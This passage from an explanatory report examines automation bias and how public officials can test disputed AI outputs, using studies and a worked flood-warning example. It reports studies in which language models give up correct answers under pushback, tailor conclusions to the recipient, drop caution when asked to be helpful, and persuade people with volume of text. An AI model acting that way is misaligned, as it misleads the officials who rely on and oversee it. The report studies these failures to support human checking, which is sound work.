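He also does not show that institutional oversight leads to better decisions, though he insists that agencies prove human oversight works. When he wrote, none of the policies he had examined required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use, so there was little experience to draw on. One official cannot measure an error rate from a few cases, which is still a strong argument for institutional checking, but there is less reason to expect that agencies will look for errors and act on what they find.

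Institutions also depend on officials to tell them what is going wrong. The bank guidance describes questions from managers who see unexpected results as valuable, and VioGén let officers who disagreed with a score record their observations, which its developers could use to improve the system. An agency that discouraged such objections would have to wait until its next audit to learn about problems its staff had already noticed.

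Someone still has to act on the case at hand. An audit the following year might have shown that VioGén underestimated the danger to women like Lobna Hemid, but the police had to decide before she left the station how to protect her.

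## Do officials notice when an output contradicts the evidence?

The officer who took Lobna Hemid's report could have raised her risk rating, but only after noticing a reason to doubt it. The same is true of any override or escalation. How often people notice that an output contradicts the evidence varies widely between studies, and seems to depend heavily on how easily they can see that evidence.

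### How experiments detect automation bias

When a benefits official approves a payment that a model wrongly recommended, the cause may not be automation bias. The file may have contained nothing that contradicted the model, or the official might have made the same mistake without it. To rule out both explanations, researchers knowingly give participants a wrong output, make evidence against it available, and have a comparison group do the same task without the output. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference in errors is probably due to the output.

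The best-known example is a simulated engine fire. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that Mosier and colleagues (1992) found that 75 per cent of pilots with a faulty automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only 25 per cent of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automated checklist seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

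These figures do not show why the pilots went wrong. Some may never have looked at the instruments, while others may have looked but trusted the checklist more. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording whether participants consult the contrary evidence. In an invented example, 100 officials receive a wrong output, and 60 of them never open the file that contradicts it. If 55 of those 60 follow the output, and so do 10 of the 40 who read the file, then 55 of the 65 errors occur because officials did not look at the evidence, and the other 10 because they read it but did not believe it. Putting the file on the same screen as the output might prevent many of the 55 errors but probably none of the 10.

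In experiments published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues attributed automation bias mainly to limited attention and effort. Participants who thought computers made better decisions than people were more likely to follow wrong advice, but the relationship was fairly weak. In the group's earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted who would follow advice that contradicted the available information. The researchers explained the difference by how easily participants could get the evidence. In the earlier work, participants could see all the relevant data with little effort, so their opinion of the computer mattered more, whereas attention and effort matter more when people have to search for the evidence.

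### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

A computer fault in Allegheny County, whose screening tool Green cited, let researchers study officials doing their normal work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decided which calls to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score was based on administrative records and reflected the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

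The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a history of welfare cases could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. Most matched or were close to the displayed scores, but some differed enough to change whether a case needed a supervisor's approval. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

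The fault did not affect the caller's account or the county's own records. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), staff could look up the correct family history in the data systems. They also sent some cases for investigation despite low scores, using their experience and information from outside the tool.

This is good evidence that the staff did not simply obey the score, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. A worker who read the records and barely looked at the score would also have departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, because the correct score came from the same records. The family benefits either way, but only a worker who notices a fault can report it. The recalculated score was also only a better estimate of risk, and the county never expected staff to follow the score in every case.

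De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had led to incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. People may therefore be better at resisting errors in one direction than in the other.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Researchers in the Netherlands looked for automation bias in decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In two experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

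This comparison differs from Mosier's. It shows whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an equivalent expert, but not whether they defer too much to both.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination.

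An agency may not see selective adherence in its overall figures. Suppose two-thirds of the wrong warnings about teachers concern the majority group, and officials reject 30 per cent of all wrong warnings. They could be rejecting 40 per cent of those about majority teachers and only 10 per cent of those about minority teachers. The agency would see the difference only if it counted the groups separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in Allegheny County and found that the tool had not significantly changed racial and socio-economic disparities.

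In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found from interviews that front-line officials most often combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. But officials cannot tell an interviewer about evidence they never noticed, so interviews probably understate the weak form of automation bias.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate

In a more recent medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

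The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation, because people often give slightly different estimates when they look at the same image twice. Everyone had the AI's help in the second round. A group that repeated the task without it would have shown how much of the 7 per cent was ordinary variation.

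Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. If an expert's first estimate was 40 per cent and the AI's was 60, the final answer would tend to be a little under 50. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which people shift their judgement towards a figure they have seen. It can be sensible, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves accuracy. But if the AI is badly wrong, an expert can reject its figure and still end up further from the truth than their first estimate was. A record of whether officials accepted or rejected each output would not show this effect.

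The pathologists' 7 per cent and the pilots' 75 per cent are not directly comparable, because such rates depend on which cases researchers count. Suppose an official would get 800 of 1,000 cases right alone, and an AI system gives wrong advice in 100 of those 800. If the official follows the wrong advice in 60 of them, those 60 errors are 6 per cent of all the decisions but 60 per cent of the cases in which the official could have caught the wrong advice.

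### Chatbot answers and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested chatbot users on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $1.10 together, and the notebook costs $1 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

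In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent of the puzzles for which it would give the right answer, but only 31.5 per cent of those for which it would give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but not well. Their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for participants without access.

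The chatbot did less harm than the 80 per cent figure suggests, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 14 percentage points. That drop is measured across all puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny. In their third experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were about as confident when it was set to give a wrong answer as when it was set to give a right one, which suggests that most of them had not noticed the errors. This is closer to the weak form of automation bias than the strong one, and the evidence participants could have checked the answers against was their own reasoning. The experiments do not establish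 the claim in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that users knew the answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

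In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92 per cent compared with 88), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Few officials get such immediate feedback on their decisions.

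The participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment service, and they solved puzzles outside any professional role. A benefits officer checking a chatbot's summary of a familiar regulation might do much better, or worse after reading 40 summaries that morning.

### Reliance that builds up over time

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, but an official may use a system for months without seeing a mistake. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them think the problem through. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance. The article gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect was or how quickly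 it developed.

A good record is a reason to trust a system, but mainly on similar tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning they can succeed at difficult tasks but fail at some that seem simpler. An official who has seen a chatbot correctly explain a complicated pension rule may not think to check whether it has copied the claimant's date of birth correctly.

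Military users may face the same problem. Defense One reported in 2026 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how LLM tools affect their users. A former senior military official suggested that the speed of deployment might be the reason.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation seems to come from how hard it is to check the output. The Dutch participants received the contrary evidence along with the prediction, and the child-welfare staff already had the call and the records. Shaw and Nave's participants had to work out the answer themselves to discover that the chatbot was wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants, identifies the difficulty of verification as one of several factors that affect the bias. It also cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera,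 who concluded that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its work is harder to check.

The type of question matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks about the present, such as identifying a fault in an aircraft, where someone could in principle find out the truth. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do, where even a good model is often wrong. The bail judges, who often rejected the algorithm's advice, fit this pattern. Officers in the same police force could therefore accept false facial recognition matches and reject accurate predictions of reoffending.

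Prior trust and workload also affect how much people rely on AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Rosbach and colleagues found greater reliance on AI under time pressure, but they cite other studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Extreme workload is a different problem because it can prevent people from checking at all. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the fault lies in how the military used the system.

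Expertise protects only partly against this. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammograms in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experts may be better at recognising a wrong answer once they examine it, but long experience of a reliable system could make them less likely to examine it.

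People also show more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse the situation, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise. A pilot told to shut down the left engine has less reason to look at the instruments than one who is shown both engine temperatures.

A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, which can make even a wrong answer seem carefully considered. Shaw and Nave think people defer more readily to answers that sound fluent and confident, but their experiments do not test this because they did not vary the fluency of the answers.

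### Saved effort or excessive trust

Psychologists have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people save effort by using the output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. The other is that they trust the system more than its accuracy justifies. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Saved effort | Excessive trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical failure** | People do not look at the contrary evidence. | People see the evidence but believe the system. |
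| **If the evidence is easier to see** | They follow far fewer wrong outputs. | They follow almost as many as before. |
| **If accuracy brings a reward** | They check more and catch more errors. | They change little unless they come to doubt the system. |
| **If they see the system fail** | They change little while checking remains hard. | They follow fewer wrong outputs, but may also reject more right ones. |

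The Dutch result fits the first explanation, since participants had the contrary evidence in front of them and showed no special deference to the algorithm. Skitka's experiments support each explanation under different conditions. Trust mattered more when the evidence was easy to see.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show which of them led people to reject more wrong answers. The rewards gave people a reason to try harder, but people could also have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable. The link between trust and following wrong advice is also hard to interpret, because participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles. Having just relied on the chatbot may have led some of them to report more trust in it.

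The two explanations also overlap. Officials who trust a system have less reason to spend time checking it, and if they never check, they will not discover that their trust was misplaced. An agency still needs to know which failure is more common among its own officials. If they are not opening the file, easier access or more time could help. If they are reading the file and believing the model anyway, the agency needs to find out why they trust the model more.

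### What laboratory error rates cannot show

Wrong outputs may be far rarer in an agency than in an experiment. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and its officials behave like the chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. They would follow 16 of the wrong outputs and reject about 7 per cent of the 980 right ones, or 72. They would therefore wrongly reject more than four times as many outputs as they wrongly followed, although following wrong answers looks like the main problem in the laboratory. The 16 wrong outputs they followed could still do more harm, depending on what the decisions were about.

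Officials would probably not behave exactly like the people in the experiment. If a system is almost always right, they may stop checking its outputs, and then they will miss more of the wrong ones but reject fewer of the right ones. But officials also know their subject, can call a colleague and may have to justify the decision later. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. A laboratory rate could therefore be too high or too low for a particular agency.

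An agency would also find it difficult to measure how often its own officials notice wrong outputs. Researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors, but an agency has to find them. If 2 per cent of its outputs are wrong, it has to establish the truth about roughly 5,000 cases to find 100 errors. If its officials caught 70 of those 100, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 60 to 80 per cent. The fault in Allegheny County's system produced a set of wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could study them only because the scores could be recalculated and the county was willing to disclose the mistake.

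## How to test a disputed output

An official who notices that an output contradicts the evidence still has to find out which is wrong. A useful test gives different results depending on whether the output is right or wrong, which is what the likelihood ratio measured in the benefits example. Phoning someone standing beside the river usually meets this standard, but asking a chatbot whether it is sure often does not.

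The procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down the exact claim and the evidence against it.
2. Find the data behind the claim, and their date.
3. Open the cited sources outside the model.
4. Split the claim into parts that someone can check.
5. Work out what else would be true if the claim were right, and look for it.
6. Run the model again with neutral wording and altered inputs.
7. Try the system on past cases with known answers.
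8. Ask a specialist who has not seen the output.

The early steps are mostly quick and may resolve the dispute. They also make the later steps more reliable, because a specialist given faulty data will probably make the same mistake as the model.

### A flood warning and a falling river

Suppose that at 2 pm a flood officer receives a forecast that the river will flow over her town's embankment, which has 300 homes behind it, at 8 pm, with a peak of 4.3 metres. A computer model calculated this from rainfall and river levels, and a chatbot turned it into a briefing with references. But the gauge upstream shows the river at 2.1 metres and falling. Water takes about five hours to travel from the gauge to the town, so the water that flows over the embankment at 8 pm should pass the gauge at 3 pm. The river there should already be rising fast.

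She starts by writing down the claim: "The river in the town will rise above 4.0 metres, the top of the embankment, by 8 pm." Below it she writes the evidence against it: "Upstream gauge at 2.1 metres and falling." A vaguer claim, such as "serious flooding is possible tonight", would be almost impossible to disprove. The exact wording also helps her see whether the forecast and the gauge conflict. The town could still flood while the gauge is falling if a stream that joins the river below the gauge is in flood. If the chatbot later changes "will rise above" to "may come close to", she has the original to compare.

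Next she looks for the data behind both the forecast and the gauge display. For each figure, she needs to know when it was measured, with what instrument and in what unit. These questions apply to the gauge as well as the model, because a gauge can fail and a morning reading is a poor guide to the river that afternoon. A chatbot's answer is harder to trace. The officer can ask it which document a statement came from, but she should treat the reply only as a hint about where to look.

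### Opening the sources

References are the easiest part of an output to test because anyone can look one up without knowing the subject. In July 2025, the Australian government published a $290,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), welfare law researcher Chris Rudge noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released a journalist's enquiry that lists two non-existent books attributed to that colleague and a journal article that also appeared not to exist. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article, which the enquiry claimed argued something different from what the report cited it to support.

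These errors came from a seemingly clerical task. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had given AI tools the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the right style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and the resulting summary contained errors. Deloitte had trained the staff to check AI outputs against the source material. Their review corrected some mistakes but missed others, perhaps because people are less likely to check the sources when they think a tool has only formatted the citations.

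Deloitte agreed to refund its last payment, which the employment department put at A$97,587. The firm said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a claim can be correct even if the reference given for it is false. But Deloitte had an obvious interest in saying so. An official who finds a false reference should treat the claim as unsourced until someone finds a real source.

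A second Australian report, on technology for checking people's ages online, had similar faults. The government published it in 2025 to support its ban on social media for children under 16. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) describes an analysis by The Guardian that found six faulty citations in one part of the report. Some of the codes that identify academic papers led to nothing, and others led to a different paper from the one named. The British organisation behind the report first denied using AI, then said it had used AI to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs but not to produce the references. Most of the report describes the organisation's own tests, so the faulty citations mainly weaken a chapter about newer methods.

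Checking a source means confirming that it exists, that it is the work the citation names, and that it supports the claim. The last check takes longest, but it is the only way to find a real source cited for a claim it does not support. The official should use a library catalogue or the publisher's website, because a chatbot that invented a reference may also invent a summary of it.

In the flood case, the briefing cites a 2019 council survey for the height of the embankment. The officer opens the survey, which gives 4.0 metres at the lowest point. If it had given 4.6 metres, the forecast peak would have been below the top, and the warning would have been wrong even if the forecast was right.

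### Splitting the claim and looking for consequences

The flood warning contains at least four claims: how much rain has fallen, how much of it will reach the river and when, how high the river will rise in the town, and how high the embankment is. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 66 per cent. Someone who judges the warning's plausibility as a whole can easily miss this. Splitting the warning into claims also shows which parts the officer can check herself (the rainfall and the embankment) and which need a hydrologist.

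She then asks what else would be true if a flood were coming. The river should be rising at a bridge between the gauge and the town, and several rainfall stations in the hills should have recorded heavy rain. Dark clouds over the hills would be poor evidence, because they also appear on many days when the river stays low. The best check is for someone to read the painted depth scale on a post beside the upstream gauge, because that reading doesn't depend on the gauge's electronics or the forecast. The officer should also ask about the stream that joins the river below the gauge, in case both the forecast and the gauge are right.

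Someone testing a disputed forecast should decide beforehand what result would change their mind. Otherwise, if the river at the bridge has risen by five centimetres, they may take it as confirmation or dismiss it depending on whether they already believe the forecast.

### Changing the wording and the inputs

A chatbot's assessment of evidence can depend on details of the question that should not matter. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested this in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, using the kind of prompts officials might write. One model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same argument to a foundation that opposes nuclear power.

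In another test, a chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians about regulating AI. It concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation when writing to the centre-left politician's office, but caution when writing to the centre-right one's. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed different worries about regulation, so it is unclear how much the names mattered. These were small tests, and similar changes sometimes made no difference.

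In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) varied the purpose of the question instead. He gave four recent LLMs six business scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to show cause and effect. In one, a firm adopted AI and its staff then wrote reports 40 per cent faster, but the firm had also changed how they worked. When Okumura asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed out specific problems of this kind in 92 to 100 per cent of their answers. When he asked for practical advice for managers, they did so in only 7 to 18 per cent.

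The exception was a practical prompt worded as "How should we judge this?" instead of as a request for help with a proposal. Three of the four models remained cautious in all ten of their answers to it. That is only one scenario, and Okumura noticed the pattern after seeing the results, but it suggests an easy precaution. The flood officer could ask the chatbot "What do these readings imply about the river level at 8 pm?" before asking it to explain why people should evacuate.

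The officer or a colleague can test the forecasting model by changing its inputs. If lowering one rainfall figure to match those of nearby stations removes the flood from the forecast, the whole warning depends on that figure, and someone should check it first. If the forecast barely changes whichever station's figure they adjust, no single bad rainfall reading can explain it.

If an irrelevant change to the prompt greatly changes the output, that is a good reason to distrust the output. Consistent output is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model with the wrong height for the embankment will give the same wrong answer however the officer phrases the question.

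### Past cases and an independent specialist

The officer also needs to know how the model has performed in similar conflicts. Suppose the agency's records contain 12 occasions when the model predicted overtopping while the upstream gauge was falling, and the river overtopped on three of them. That suggests a 25 per cent chance that the forecast is right, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 5 to 57 per cent. With 300 homes at risk, a 25 per cent chance is high enough to put crews on standby while she continues testing.

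She cannot build such a record in an afternoon, so the agency should have it ready. The test cases should include days when nothing happened as well as famous floods, or a model that always predicts disaster will appear excellent. The developers should not have used these cases to build the model. For a chatbot, the cases should preferably date from after its training, because it may have learned about an older flood from news reports. A short test proves little, even if the system makes no mistakes.

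The last step is to ask a specialist who has not seen the output. If the officer tells a hydrologist that the model predicts 4.3 metres and asks whether that sounds right, the figure will probably influence the answer, as the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists. It is better to send the hydrologist the rainfall and river readings and ask how high the river will get in the town tonight. But the specialist also needs sound data. A hydrologist given a spreadsheet with a rainfall figure ten times too high may predict a flood too, and the officer could mistake this for independent confirmation.

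### Two possible results

The officer might find that the gauge display is stuck and the model is right, or that the model used rainfall in the wrong unit and the gauge is right.

| Test | Stuck gauge display | Unit error in the rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| **Time of the gauge reading** | 9.40 am. The data link failed, and the screen still shows the last reading and its downward arrow. | 1.55 pm. The gauge is working. |
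| **Rainfall since 10 am** | Three stations recorded 58 to 66 mm, and the weather radar agrees. | One station shows 64 mm and its neighbours 6 and 7. Its new instrument reports tenths of a millimetre, so the true figure is 6.4 mm. |
| **Painted scale beside the gauge** | 3.4 metres and rising | 2.1 metres and falling |
| **River at the bridge** | Half a metre higher than at noon | Slightly lower than at noon |
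| **Forecast with one rainfall figure changed** | The peak stays above 4.1 metres, whichever figure she lowers. | With 6.4 mm, the peak drops from 4.3 to 2.4 metres. |
| **Hydrologist's own estimate** | 4.1 to 4.5 metres | Below 2.5 metres |
| **Decision** | Follow the forecast. | Reject the forecast and report the unit error. |

In the stuck-display case, the officer's established knowledge was a real observation but more than four hours old. The river had been falling at 9.40, before the heavy rain began. An official who trusted the gauge because it was a direct measurement would have rejected a true warning.

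The same station may feed models for other towns, so the unit error could affect their forecasts too. Rejecting this forecast would protect her own town from a needless evacuation, but she would have to report the error to prevent more false warnings.

### Asking the model to check itself

The quickest test of a chatbot is to ask "Are you sure?", but the reply is hard to interpret. *Certainty robustness* (2026) proposes such a test and lists four possible results: the model may keep a right answer, abandon a right answer, correct a wrong answer, or repeat a wrong answer. The user sees only whether the answer changed, which does not show whether it is right.

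Models can abandon a large share of their right answers when challenged. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The least stable model, a small version of Meta's Llama, gave up 97 per cent of its right answers, and the most stable gave up 17.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave up 23 per cent, which rose to 30 per cent when the researchers told the model it had written the opposing argument itself in an earlier session.

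The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so models that work through a problem before answering may do better. They also challenged only right answers, so the results don't show whether models keep right answers more often than wrong ones. If they don't, an official can't treat a model's refusal to change its answer as evidence that the answer is right. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that some newer models resisted social pressure that had worked on earlier ones, though other kinds of argument could still make them give way.

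A follow-up question works better if it names what the model should reconsider. When the models Okumura tested had given advice without mentioning the weak evidence, he asked them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". They then identified specific problems in 71 to 100 per cent of those cases. But the evidence was weak in every scenario, so the study cannot show whether the same question would also lead models to criticise well-supported conclusions.

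Arguing with the chatbot is worse, because the official may lose the argument even when the output is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems and people to change strangers' opinions on British policy in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues beforehand and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

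The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The researchers measured changes of opinion, not whether the opinions were true, and they instructed the AI to persuade. An official who asks a chatbot to defend its answer is giving it a similar instruction. Asking for one short claim that someone can check outside the conversation would probably reduce the risk, though the study did not test this.

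A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also a poor test, because it may not show how the answer arose. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, intervened inside models to change their answers and found that a model's stated judgement could then change to match. An explanation is still worth reading for facts the official can verify. In the flood case, a sentence such as "64 mm fell at the northern station" is useful even if the figure did not influence the forecast, because she can look up the reading.

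Stated confidence has similar problems. In AlgorithmWatch's test with the two politicians, the chatbot reached opposite conclusions and rated its confidence in each as "Medium". A confidence rating is useful only if someone has checked such ratings against results on similar questions.

### When a second model helps

Asking another model is better than asking the same one again, but their errors tend to coincide, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared LLMs' wrong answers. Suppose two chatbots each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 60 of the same questions, and on 40 of those they give the same wrong answer. They will then disagree on 100 questions and agree on 900:

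| | First chatbot right | First chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The two agree** | 860 | 40 |
| **The two disagree** | 40 | 60 |

Disagreement raises the chance that the first chatbot is wrong from 10 to 60 per cent, so it is a good reason to investigate. The second chatbot may be wrong too, since in 20 of the 100 disagreements both are. Agreement lowers the chance of an error only from 10 to about 4 per cent, and 40 of the first chatbot's 100 mistakes go undetected, which would be too many for a decision as serious as boarding a ship.

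Showing the second model the first one's answer makes the problem worse. Kawada and Kellis tested 12 LLMs and found that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it is a mistake the model would tend to make itself. They also found that recognising an error does not always stop a model from using it. In one type of logic puzzle, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid in one trial adopted it in another trial 93 to 100 per cent of the time. An official should therefore get the second model's own answer first. If the second model then reviews the first one's work, the official should read its verdict on each claim as well as its final conclusion.

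Models used as reviewers also accept reassurance too easily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked LLMs to audit code for security flaws using notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and others were false alarms that a check was missing when it was there. False assurances reduced the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

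Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One instruction, to treat the assurances as claims to verify, seemed to work well at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Accuracy improved when the model checked each note against the code separately and was shown which notes had turned out to be false before it gave its verdict. Under false assurances, one model gained 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

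The study covered only code, where the model had everything it needed to check the notes, but the flood officer can still learn from it. If she asks a second model to review the forecast along with a note that "all gauges are operating normally", it may accept the note without checking it. She should give it the readings with their times and units and ask it to check each assurance separately. It might then detect the reading from 9.40 am or the rainfall figure ten times higher than its neighbours. It would not find a fault that leaves no trace in the data, so someone may still have to visit the gauge.

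### Two models arguing before a human judge

Another approach is to have two models argue for opposing answers and let a person decide. This avoids one danger of arguing with a single chatbot, that nobody presents the other side.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate between AI models on reading-comprehension questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the models could see the text, but they could support their arguments to the human judges with quotations that software had verified. Judges who read the debates chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who answered without help from the models.

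That is a large improvement, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One of the two answers to each question was right, the text contained the evidence, and the judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. In a dispute about a ship's cargo, both models might argue from the same mistaken report, or neither might be defending the true answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed that models can readily persuade another model of a wrong answer, so good arguments for both answers do not mean that both are equally likely.

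An official can still use a debate between two models to find something worth checking. She could have one argue that the river will overtop the embankment and the other that it will not, and ask each for the observation that would most weaken the opposing case. If both answers are the water level at the upstream gauge, she should send someone to read the painted scale there, and she no longer needs to decide which model argued better.

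### A ten-minute version

With only ten minutes, an official should skip the long conversation with the chatbot and concentrate on the checks most likely to change the decision:

1. Spend one minute writing down the claim, with its number, place and time, and the main evidence against it.
2. Spend three minutes checking the time and unit of the most important figures on both sides. For a written report, open the source on which the conclusion depends.
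3. Spend four minutes getting one fresh observation that does not come from the model, for example by phoning someone who can see the river.
4. Use the last two minutes to call a specialist or the duty manager, and start any precaution that is easy to reverse.

In the flood case, the second step could reveal either the stuck display or the unit error. If the checks don't settle the matter, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Evacuating 300 homes unnecessarily is costly, but people who stay could die if the embankment overtops, so the officer might reasonably begin evacuating even if the forecast was probably wrong.

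### Claims an official cannot test

Some claims need escalation however carefully the official works:

- **The evidence is out of reach.** A supplier may refuse to disclose a model's inputs, or the official may lack clearance to read the intelligence behind a report.
- **The question needs expertise the official lacks.** The flood officer can compare the water level with the height of the embankment, but only an engineer can judge whether the soaked earth inside it might give way before the water reaches the top.
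- **The claim is about the effect of a policy.** If a chatbot concludes that a new benefit rule will increase employment, checking its figures is not enough. Someone has to judge what would have happened without the rule.
- **There are no comparable past cases.** A forecast of a flood higher than any on record may be right, but the model's performance in ordinary floods is weak evidence for it.
- **Every available check depends on the same source.** If the forecast, the map and the second model all use the same rainfall station, their agreement cannot show that the station is working.
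- **The test would take too long or do harm.** An official cannot wait until 8 pm to see whether the embankment overtops.

The official can often test part of such a claim before passing it on. A caseworker may not be able to judge whether a chatbot has interpreted a benefits law correctly, but can at least check whether the law exists, whether the quoted words appear in it and whether they are still in force.

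## Do training and interface design make challenges better?

The tests for a disputed output are useful only if an official decides to start them. Agencies try to improve that decision by training officials and changing what they see on screen. Training can teach general AI literacy, warn about automation bias, or give officials practice on cases where the system fails. The evidence is most encouraging for practice, although it comes from small experiments.

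Each of these measures is an improvement only if it helps people catch more wrong outputs without leading them to challenge many more correct ones.

### General AI literacy

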